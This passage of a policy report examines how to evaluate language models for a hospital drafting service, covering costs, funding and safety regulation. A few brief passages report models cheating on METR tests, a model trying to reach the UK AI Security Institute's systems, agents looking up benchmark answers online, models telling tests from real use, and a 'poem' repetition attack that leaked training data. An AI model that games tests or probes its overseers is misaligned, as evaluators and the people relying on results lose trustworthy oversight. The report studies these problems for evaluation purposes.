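*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares tests of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The character Grover walks through rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. A benchmark is also finite, so it can't cover all the text that people might type into a language model.

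Some failures come from inputs that a tester would be very unlikely to think of. In 2023, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it produced several megabytes of sensitive training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite this as an example of a weakness that existing safety tests can miss.

The hospital can estimate a failure rate by testing the service on a random sample of the records it will process. It doesn't need a complete list of possible requests, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview every voter. Estimating the rate is much harder for a general chatbot, whose uses keep changing, and for any system open to attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users would never send. A service that reads only the hospital's own records and writes only one kind of document avoids much of this problem.

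### What money and rules could change

More money would help most with developing shared tests and definitions of failure. Rules or contracts would do more to get developers to disclose information and keep tested versions available, and to make reliability affect sales. The only mainly scientific limit is that nobody can list every request a model might receive, though neither money nor rules would fully remove any of the other causes.

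| Cause | What money could do | What rules or access could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and sales follow capability scores | Fund careers and prizes in evaluation | Make reliability results a condition of purchase | Pressure to look good on whatever the test measures |
| Developers hold the information | Pay for more outside testers | Require test reports and notice of changes | Details too dangerous to publish |
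| No single buyer will pay | Build shared tests | Let hospitals pool records | Differences between hospitals |
| Results expire | Pay for faster retesting | Keep tested versions available | Unpredictable effects of each update |
| No agreed definition of failure | Pay clinicians to write definitions and complete the cases | Let a professional body settle disputes | Disagreement that nobody can yet explain |
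| Nobody can list every request | Test larger samples | Restrict the system to a narrow use | Rare and hostile requests outside the sample |

### Neglect, difficulty or a young field?

People who blame neglect can point to easy steps that evaluators have skipped. In a study of 24 leading benchmarks that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Running a test again requires no scientific advance. If difficulty were the main obstacle, we would expect evaluators to have at least taken the easy steps.

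But skilled evaluators with money and early access struggle too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but could not get a robust time horizon because the model cheated. Notes from the Circus recounts that a model tested by the UK's government-backed AI Security Institute ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives weight to both explanations. It warns that tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour in use and that models increasingly distinguish testing from use, but also that developers have reasons to withhold important information.

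A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and developers change them between versions. Issues in Science and Technology overstates the case when it argues that AI is unusually hard to measure because models adapt to a test while taking it, without anyone having to work out how to raise the score. A hospital can avoid most adaptation to its test by keeping its cases from the supplier.

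Others think the field is young and growing at a normal rate. Almost 55% of the critiques Eriksson and colleagues collected from the decade to 2024 date from 2023 or later. Hardt acknowledges that researchers long took benchmarks for granted and didn't work out the methodology, but describes a growing body of work that now does. In early 2025, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) still found no structured guide to evaluating a model for a particular use. By September 2026, NIST had published a manual for planning evaluations with human testers. That summer, Epoch AI was advertising for a researcher to write critiques of benchmarks.

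Medicine was not much quicker. The streptomycin trial that became the model for modern drug testing was published in 1948, but American law did not require companies to prove that their medicines worked until 1962. The comparison makes the slow progress in evaluating language models look normal, but it also suggests that good methods can exist for years before sellers have to use them.

Neglect better explains the lack of good evaluations for narrow services with modest targets. Ruling out a rate of one serious failure in 1,000 drafts requires about a week of the hospital's drafts and no new science. Difficulty better explains why nobody can certify a general-purpose model, or show by testing alone that a drafting service fails less than once in a million drafts. The field's methods are maturing, but the fall in environmental reporting shows that developers can abandon a practice they had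 already learned.

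## What would adequate evaluation cost, and who would pay?

Even when a test requires no new science, people have to read the drafts. Suppose a clinician whose time costs $120 an hour needs ten minutes to check a draft carefully, so each check costs $20. Ruling out a serious failure rate of one in 1,000 requires checking 3,000 drafts, which would cost $60,000. The hospital's limit of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 drafts, or 5,000 hours of reading, which would cost $600,000. If the supplier releases four versions a year and the hospital tests each one from scratch, the hospital would pay $2.4 million a year.

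The corrections for similar cases and for errors that checkers miss raise the number of drafts to 71,000, which would cost $1.42 million per version. Even the lower figure, $2.4 million a year, is a lot for one hospital. At 1,000 drafts a day, it comes to about $6.60 per draft. If the service saves a doctor five minutes per draft, worth $10, testing alone would use up two-thirds of the saving.

### The parts of the bill

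Computation is usually cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on computing for 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The cost was low partly because software can do most of the scoring on these benchmarks, so nobody had to pay an expert to mark each run.

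A drafting service needs less computing than an agent. Suppose it reads a 10,000-token record and writes a 500-token draft. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, 30,000 drafts would cost about $5,600 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of what the clinicians would cost.

The $40,000 also leaves out the researchers' own work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, and that running one without parallel computing could take weeks. They built software that spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and cuts the setup to hours. They then used language models to search the agents' logs, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one scaffold had been leaking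 test data and had to discard runs they had already paid for, so a realistic budget should include repeating some tests.

The table gives an invented first-year budget for the hospital. Only the token prices behind the first row are real.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Four versions, at Claude Opus 4.1's prices | $22,500 |
| Expert checking | 30,000 drafts for each of four versions | $2.4 million |
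| New secret test cases | 3,000 cases at 20 minutes each | $120,000 |
| Field trial | 94,000 patients at $20 each for follow-up | $1.88 million |
| Monitoring after release | 20 drafts a day at ten minutes each | $146,000 |
| Staff | An engineer and a statistician at $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Total | | About $4.9 million |

Each new test case takes 20 minutes because someone has to remove the patient's details from the record and decide on the right instructions. The field trial is the one described earlier, which could detect whether the service halves a rate of one serious error per 1,000 patients. The $20 per patient for follow-up would cover little more than a phone call and a look at the record.

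Checking 20 drafts a day would detect only a large deterioration. If the failure rate rose to one in 500, the checkers would find one every 25 days on average. At one in 10,000, they would wait more than a year on average.

Realistic conditions can be the most expensive part of an experiment with people. To find out whether showing sources helps clinicians catch wrong doses, the hospital needs about 120 planted errors. If it plants one error in every 20 drafts and each draft takes two minutes to review, the clinicians' time costs $9,600. At the more natural rate of one error in every 1,000 drafts, it costs $480,000. The cheaper experiment would probably overstate how many errors clinicians catch.

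### What the hospital could save

The hospital can start with 500 drafts, at a cost of $10,000, and reject the service if it finds a serious failure. Stopping early adds no error if those drafts count towards the 30,000, because a service that failed among them would have failed the full test anyway. But it saves money only on bad services, since a good one still has to go through the whole test.

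The other savings all depend on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Method | Drafts that clinicians read | Cost per version | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 30,000 | $600,000 | Chance, up to the 5% the test allows |
| Complex patients only | 1,600 | $32,000 | Failures among simpler patients |
| Automatic pre-screening | 1,700 | $33,000 | Failures the program doesn't flag |
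| Test shared by ten hospitals, plus a local check | 3,000 locally and a tenth of 30,000 | $120,000 | Faults particular to one hospital |
| Rereading only what changed since the last version | 600 | $12,000 | Changes the comparison doesn't detect |

Testing only complex patients is enough if drafts for simpler patients fail no more than once in 200,000. If those drafts fail once in 5,000, their failures alone put the service at almost twice the hospital's limit, and the test can't detect them.

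Suppose a pre-screening program flags 90% of serious failures and 5% of good drafts. The hospital would generate about 33,300 drafts to make up for the missed failures, and clinicians would read only the flagged ones. But if the program actually flags 60% of failures, a clean result rules out only failure rates above one in 6,700. Reading the cleared drafts is a poor way to discover this. A service at the limit would produce about three serious failures in the whole batch, and a program that flags 90% of them would miss a third of one on average. The hospital could spend another $630,000 on reading every cleared draft and probably find nothing. It would have to test the program with planted errors instead, and the test would be reliable only if they resembled real ones.

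A shared test spreads the cost across hospitals, but their records differ. Suppose the layout of one hospital's records makes the service fail once in 5,000 drafts. A local check of 3,000 drafts would have a 55% chance of finding no failure.

After the initial test in the first year, rereading only the changes saves the most money. One full test and three such comparisons would cost $636,000, compared with $2.4 million for four full tests. But any mistake the clinicians made in judging the first version would carry over to the later ones. The hospital must also know when the version has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping the same access point, so a contract that fixes the version needs a way to check compliance.

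Combining these methods can also combine their errors. If a hospital pre-screened only the complex patients' drafts, it might read fewer than 100 of them, and its conclusion would then depend almost entirely on its assumptions.

### Who pays now

The American government spends little on evaluation. The Commerce Department center that tests advanced models, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current figure at $11.0 million and shows a request for $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. The same request would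 cut the total budget of NIST, which houses the center, from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

Congress may provide more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the center in law. In November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) described a pending bill, which Obernolte co-wrote, that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Even if that bill passes, Congress usually has to appropriate such money in a separate vote.

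Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger and steadier budget. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to 2029/30. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, half the £240 million planned for those four years. According to DSIT, the institute has tested more than 30 models and employs over 100 technical staff. The institute also reports more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

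Little of this money helps a hospital choose a drafting service. The American request, for instance, emphasises cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and the analysis of Chinese models, which are reasonable priorities for a government because no hospital could investigate them. But testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon doesn't show whether it will leave a drug such as warfarin out of a discharge letter.

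Philanthropists pay for much of the independent work. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences help fund the Princeton group that leads the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and OpenAI and Google have given the group free credits for testing their models. METR also relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but has used free access and computing credits from them. Such credits save outside evaluators from having to pay a developer in order to criticise its product, but also make them dependent on the developer's goodwill.

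Developers probably spend more on evaluation than anyone else, but they rarely publish the amount. A published figure would also be hard to interpret, because a company may run the same test to improve a model, advertise it and check its safety. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a shared fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, including evaluation, which is one of the few public figures.

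### A public programme with secret data

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that could reduce the cost of shared tests. AITE tests models on data that NIST keeps secret, so developers can't train on it. Organisations can take part in two ways (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits an original dataset and a task, and receives measurements of how well leading models perform the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

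The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's announcement, the tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand in four phases:

1. It will accept a very limited number of further tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders.
2. It will accept a small number, chosen to increase the variety of tasks and ways of measuring performance.
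3. It will accept a large number and concentrate on handling the volume.
4. It will keep growing and adapt to new needs.

NIST eventually wants to have hundreds of tests, added in phases. It has set no dates for the phases, and their timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the early phases, it will favour datasets that are easy to add and likely to have a large impact.

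A group of hospitals could in principle submit discharge records, and NIST would host the evaluation, providing neutrality and secrecy that the hospitals would struggle to provide themselves. The hospitals would still have to find a dependable way to score free text and pay pharmacists to write the correct instructions. Participation is voluntary, so a supplier with a weak service could decline to take part. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that a result is not an endorsement. A hospital would still need to test services locally, though it could use the results to choose which ones.

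### Drug trials and data centres

Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated the cost of the main trials behind 59 drugs that American regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. The median trial cost $19 million, about eight times the hospital's yearly bill for checking drafts. Companies evidently can pay for expensive evidence when they can't sell a product without it. (Whether any law requires similar evidence for language models is a separate question.)

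The comparison doesn't show that testing a language model is cheap, because a drug company can spread the cost of a trial over years of sales, while the hospital would be paying to test a version that serves one department in one building and may last three months. And checking 30,000 drafts measures only how often the drafts are seriously wrong, whereas a drug trial measures whether patients do better.

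Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). One percent of that would pay for the same $2.4 million of testing at each of about 3,000 hospitals. This is good evidence that the industry as a whole could afford far more evaluation, though some of the money is for things other than AI, and companies invest it because they expect a return.

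Money alone wouldn't provide enough clinicians to do the testing. Testing separately at 3,000 hospitals would take 60 million hours of their time a year, the work of about 35,000 full-time clinicians. Taking that many clinicians away from patients could easily do more harm than the errors they found. Sharing tests therefore matters even if someone else would pay for separate ones.

### Who should pay

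Developers and suppliers have the money, and they profit from the product. If they pay for evaluation, the cost becomes part of the price, as it does with drugs. But a supplier that chooses and pays its own evaluator will prefer a lenient one, which gives evaluators who want more work a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this conflict can be. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the particulate limit, when independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors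 were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a hospital discharge instruction is dangerous. Still, the result suggests that the polluter can safely pay for the audit if somebody else chooses the auditor and checks the work.

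Deployers such as the hospital know their patients and routines, and they suffer if the service fails. They have good reason to want an honest test before buying, but less reason afterwards, when a bad result means admitting a mistake, giving up the time the service saves and perhaps creating evidence for a lawsuit. Small hospitals may also be unable to pay for testing, so relying on deployers would protect patients unevenly.

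Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to measure it well. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But insurers care about claims, and many patients harmed by a wrong instruction will never file one. An insurer can also protect itself more cheaply by excluding AI from its policies, or keep its test results private to gain an advantage over competitors.

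The state can pay for tests that benefit everyone and publish the results, as the American road safety agency does with its crash tests. But it may also want its national industry to succeed, and since 2026 critics have had reason to worry about this conflict of interest at CAISI, the US AI testing agency. ABC News reports that the agency has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and that officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials there. Critics fear that the agency's findings could be softened to suit industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more influence and money. Neither group can yet point to an altered result, but outsiders are unlikely to spot one while the reports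 stay unpublished.

Governments can also depend on the companies they examine. HM Treasury expects up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory separate from the AI Security Institute. When a benefits office uses a model to decide claims, the state is deploying it, so a test by another branch of the same government isn't fully independent.

The best arrangement for the hospital is probably for suppliers to pay a fee into a pool they don't control. If ten hospitals each produced 1,000 drafts a day, a fee of about 66 cents per draft would cover four full tests a year. The pool's managers would choose the evaluators, recheck a sample of their judgments and publish the results, including the failures. Each hospital would still pay for its own local check, since only it can supply the records and only its patients benefit. Public money would be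 most useful for developing agreed definitions of serious failure and for funding local checks at hospitals that can't afford them.

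## What do safety regulators require, and does it cover language models?

An evaluator paid from a shared pool still needs to know what result a service must achieve to pass. Regulators of aircraft, industrial equipment and medical devices have spent decades on this problem. Some of their targets are far stricter than the hospital's limit of one serious failure in 10,000 drafts. To show that they meet these targets, manufacturers use both test results and evidence about how they designed and built the product, and much of the latter is hard to produce for a language model.

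### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this limit from accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. Less severe failures have looser limits, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is.

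Butler and Finelli showed why nobody can test a system for long enough to confirm such a figure. Manufacturers instead combine the known failure rates of physical parts to calculate how often several would fail together. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rates. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, therefore assigns it no failure probability. The standard sets objectives for how engineers develop and check the software, with 71 for the most critical kind and 26 for the least critical kind that has any.

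Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and a pump is running. The engineers need one pair of tests in which changing only the pressure changes the result, and another in which only switching the pump on or off does.

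The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to the aircraft's functions. For the software behind them, regulators accept a demanding method instead of a measured failure rate. The evidence that this method makes software reliable enough is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from aviation's good safety record.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard used in industries such as chemicals, covers equipment that prevents accidents, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels. The permitted failure rate for each level depends on whether the equipment has to act more than once a year.

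| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if used at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if used more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

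The hospital's limit of one serious failure in 10,000 drafts should be compared with the per-hour column, although it matches the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in the other column. At 1,000 drafts a day, the limit allows a serious failure every 240 hours, whereas even level 1 allows only one every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To meet level 1, the service could fail seriously no more than once in about 4.2 million drafts. The comparison is harsh, because a clinician checks each draft before it can harm anyone, whereas the standard's figures apply to the protective equipment itself. But it shows that a failure rate that sounds low per use can still produce many failures a year.

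Engineers show that a system meets a level partly by calculation. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. The standard requires engineers to allow for shared causes of failure, such as a power cut. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 20,000 times. For software, the standard recommends techniques for each level. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, but this advice doesn't cover every use of AI.

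### Clinical evidence for medical devices

Medical regulators usually don't set a single acceptable failure rate for all devices. They ask whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, so the acceptable error rate depends on the use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its makers had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The targets were to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and to clear more than 82.5% of those without it, and the software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

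The first result's point estimate met the target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software would have failed the hospital's stricter rule, which is based on the worse end of the interval. But a missed case of eye disease may still be found at the next screening, and many patients would otherwise not have been screened.

Many medical devices reach the American market without a new clinical trial. Instead, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may require only laboratory tests or old patient data. A buyer therefore can't tell from the phrase "FDA-cleared" how much clinical evidence there is.

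### What these methods assume

These methods work best when engineers can specify what the product should do. IDx-DR had only a few possible outputs, and experts could establish the right one for each patient. A discharge instruction has too many acceptable wordings for a specification to list. The hospital can write down some requirements, such as including every current prescription with the right dose, and it can test these most convincingly.

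Tracing requirements through the design is even harder. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can identify which of them implement a requirement such as "never omit warfarin". Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either, because the program that runs the model is fairly short. A single prompt could exercise most of it while revealing almost nothing about how the model handles other prompts.

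The older methods also assume that a product's makers assess any change to it. Engineers who alter one function of an aircraft's software can analyse which other functions the change affects, but nobody can do this for a retrained language model.

Conventional engineering can also rest on a false assumption about people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, crews facing several alarms at once did not regain control, and 346 people died. American accident investigators later criticised that assumption. A hospital that assumes its clinicians will catch 90% of wrong doses could make a similar mistake.

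Engineers don't have to certify a component they can't analyse if they can keep it from causing harm. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses using conventional software to supervise an AI component. In the hospital, the program that compares drafts with current prescriptions could do this by blocking any draft that doesn't match. Engineers could specify, trace and freeze that program, so most of the safety claim for those errors could rest on it. The program couldn't reliably catch a misleading sentence about when to stop a tablet, because no simple rule defines what is misleading.

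### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. An AI system that a public authority uses to help decide who receives benefits is generally high-risk. The Act's definition of AI includes language models but not software that only applies rules written by people. A provider may argue that its system is exempt because it does only preparatory work, unless the system profiles people. The hospital's drafting service is harder to classify. As adopted, the Act treats medical software as high-risk if it needs approval from an outside assessor under the EU's medical device rules, so the classification depends largely on whether the service counts as a medical device.

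The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation and logs, and tell customers how accurate it is. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, though awareness doesn't ensure that they catch errors.

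The provider must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. This is close to what the hospital needs, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including benefits, the provider also assesses its own compliance. A provider could therefore choose a threshold of one failure in 100 and argue that it was appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed couldn't cite a number in the law.

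These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for listed uses, such as benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing detailed standards for the Act's general requirements. Once the European Commission formally lists a standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. The bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. They released the first draft, on quality management, for comment that October and aimed to finish the main set by the end of 2026. Because these standards must cover many kinds of AI,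 they are more likely to describe how to choose a threshold than to set one for medication instructions.

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers follow them. For the most capable models, the code requires developers to run reproducible evaluations and show that the results hold outside the test. But it concerns large-scale dangers such as help with making weapons, so a model whose developer follows it may still be unsuitable for a hospital ward.

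### American rules

The FDA has authority over some language-model services but not others. A 2016 law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The supplier of the drafting service might rely on this exclusion, because a clinician checks each draft. But the exclusion depends on whether the clinician can review the basis for the draft, and studies of automation bias suggest that many would not review it closely. The service could then be exempt from FDA oversight because clinicians check its drafts, even though nobody had measured how well they do so.

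In November 2024, the agency asked outside advisers about devices that use generative AI, and a year later it asked about such devices for mental health. Their advice isn't binding and doesn't set a pass mark. A supplier that does need authorisation would have to show that its particular device is safe and effective for the stated use.

The FDA has a more developed way of handling updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results it will accept and what harm the changes might cause. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The hospital's idea of rerunning each version on the same 30,000 patients could be part of such a plan. However, the plan has to describe specific changes, so a plan to use whatever model the supplier releases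 next probably wouldn't qualify.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office sets rules for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the system in use, train the people who run it, provide human oversight and let people appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using such systems, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. A federal benefits office must therefore test a model that decides claims, but it chooses the test and the acceptable result. The memorandum doesn't apply to private hospitals or state benefits offices.

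Agencies may get more help with the tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership, announced in March 2026, between NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. They plan to do hands-on testing in real federal workflows and produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. A separate draft contract clause would give the government the right to evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would grade systems or whether it would publish the results.

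Bank supervisors have long required something closer to independent evaluation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal banking regulator issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to have people who didn't build a model challenge its design, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it in use. The process is good, but the regulators set no acceptable error rate, and they defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. That definition covers a language model that scores loan applicants but arguably not one that drafts letters to them.

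Some states have focused on who checks the systems. Illinois has an audit law, and California has planned a registry of AI auditors. Independent auditors could reduce the conflict of interest in suppliers judging their own systems. But a registry doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, and auditors can only compare a system with criteria that somebody has already chosen.

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

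In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, which gives voluntary advice on running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but considers them useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

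Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers behind the reliability study, argues that the draft concentrates too much on capability. It points out that NIST's own risk management framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft discusses running each test question several times, but mainly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty. The comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, add the other tests from the reliability study and ask evaluators to report the worst failures as well as the average.

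They also suggest that claims about a model should depend on how people will use it. They argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone. Their most ambitious suggestion is to use reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions, as aviation does, but they don't propose any numbers.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups make a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They argue that an evaluation can follow the draft faithfully and still miss discrimination, because the draft gives too little guidance on testing for it. NFHA had tried the draft by testing whether language models steered homebuyers towards different areas according to race. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators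 chose what to measure.

The groups want evaluators to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, and whether its results are worse overall for some groups of people. A benefits office would need both checks, because changing only an applicant's stated race could reveal the first problem but would miss a postcode rule that disadvantages one racial group without mentioning race. The groups also want stricter standards for areas such as healthcare, housing and criminal justice, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a system proves unfit.

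In the housing test, people who checked the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automatic scorer had missed. NFHA also warns that a provider may withdraw the grading model, which would break the evaluation. A hospital that plans to repeat a test for years would need a replacement grader and a way to check that it scores to the same standard.

### Wider guidance from NIST and its partners abroad

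NIST's next draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), extends evaluation beyond benchmarks to whole systems. It was announced in August, and comments closed on 6 October 2026. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework sets out four stages in which an organisation works from its own objectives to a custom assessment made up of several "events", like a decathlon. The hospital might choose a test on old records, a trial with planted errors and a period of shadowing.

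This flexibility suits a framework meant for everything from image classifiers to agents, but it leaves the hard choices to the organisation. A careless hospital could set an easy objective and still complete every stage. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. It suggests that NIST is trying to avoid this by making organisations state their objectives first.

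In an outline for an international testing standard, NIST explained that AI and the methods for testing it were changing too fast for detailed recommendations. A rule making SWE-bench Verified the official test of programming ability, for example, would have locked in its faulty answer keys. But this is a stronger argument against requiring particular benchmarks than against limiting failure rates, because a limit of one serious failure in 10,000 drafts would mean the same thing however the next model worked.

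International guidance is more detailed but narrower. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The network's members are the EU and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, this was the network's first such document, completed in time for a July meeting in Seoul. It builds on AI 800-2 and still links to that document's initial draft.

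Much of its advice would help the hospital. Evaluators should record the model version, provider and settings, begin with small trial runs, and check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. They should keep the cases used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final test. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70–80% of the cases for adjustment and the rest for the final test.

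That split would be wasteful for a hospital trying to confirm a low failure rate. Of 3,000 cases, only 600 to 900 would remain for the final test, and finding no failures in them would rule out failure rates above about one in 200 to one in 300. Finding none in all 3,000 would rule out rates above about one in 1,000. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of cases available for adjustment matters more. A hospital that buys a finished service has nothing to adjust, so it could keep every case for the final test.

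The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the interpretation of results outside the document's scope. It also leaves out tests of agents' reliability, assessments that need specialist knowledge and studies of whether a system helps its users do a task better. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft on the last of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the American government has begun to use for AI.)

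| Rule or guidance | Legal force | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety rules | Binding | A pass mark for aircraft functions and a method for software |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Pass marks and recommended methods |
| FDA device review | Binding | A judgment on each device, sometimes with a numerical target |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A process, with thresholds chosen by the provider |
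| White House memorandum | Binding on federal agencies | A process |
| Bank guidance of 2011 | Supervisory guidance | A process |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Methods for running benchmarks |
| TEVV-Athlon | Voluntary draft | A process |
| International best practice | Voluntary | Methods for running automated tests |

### Where a pass mark could come from

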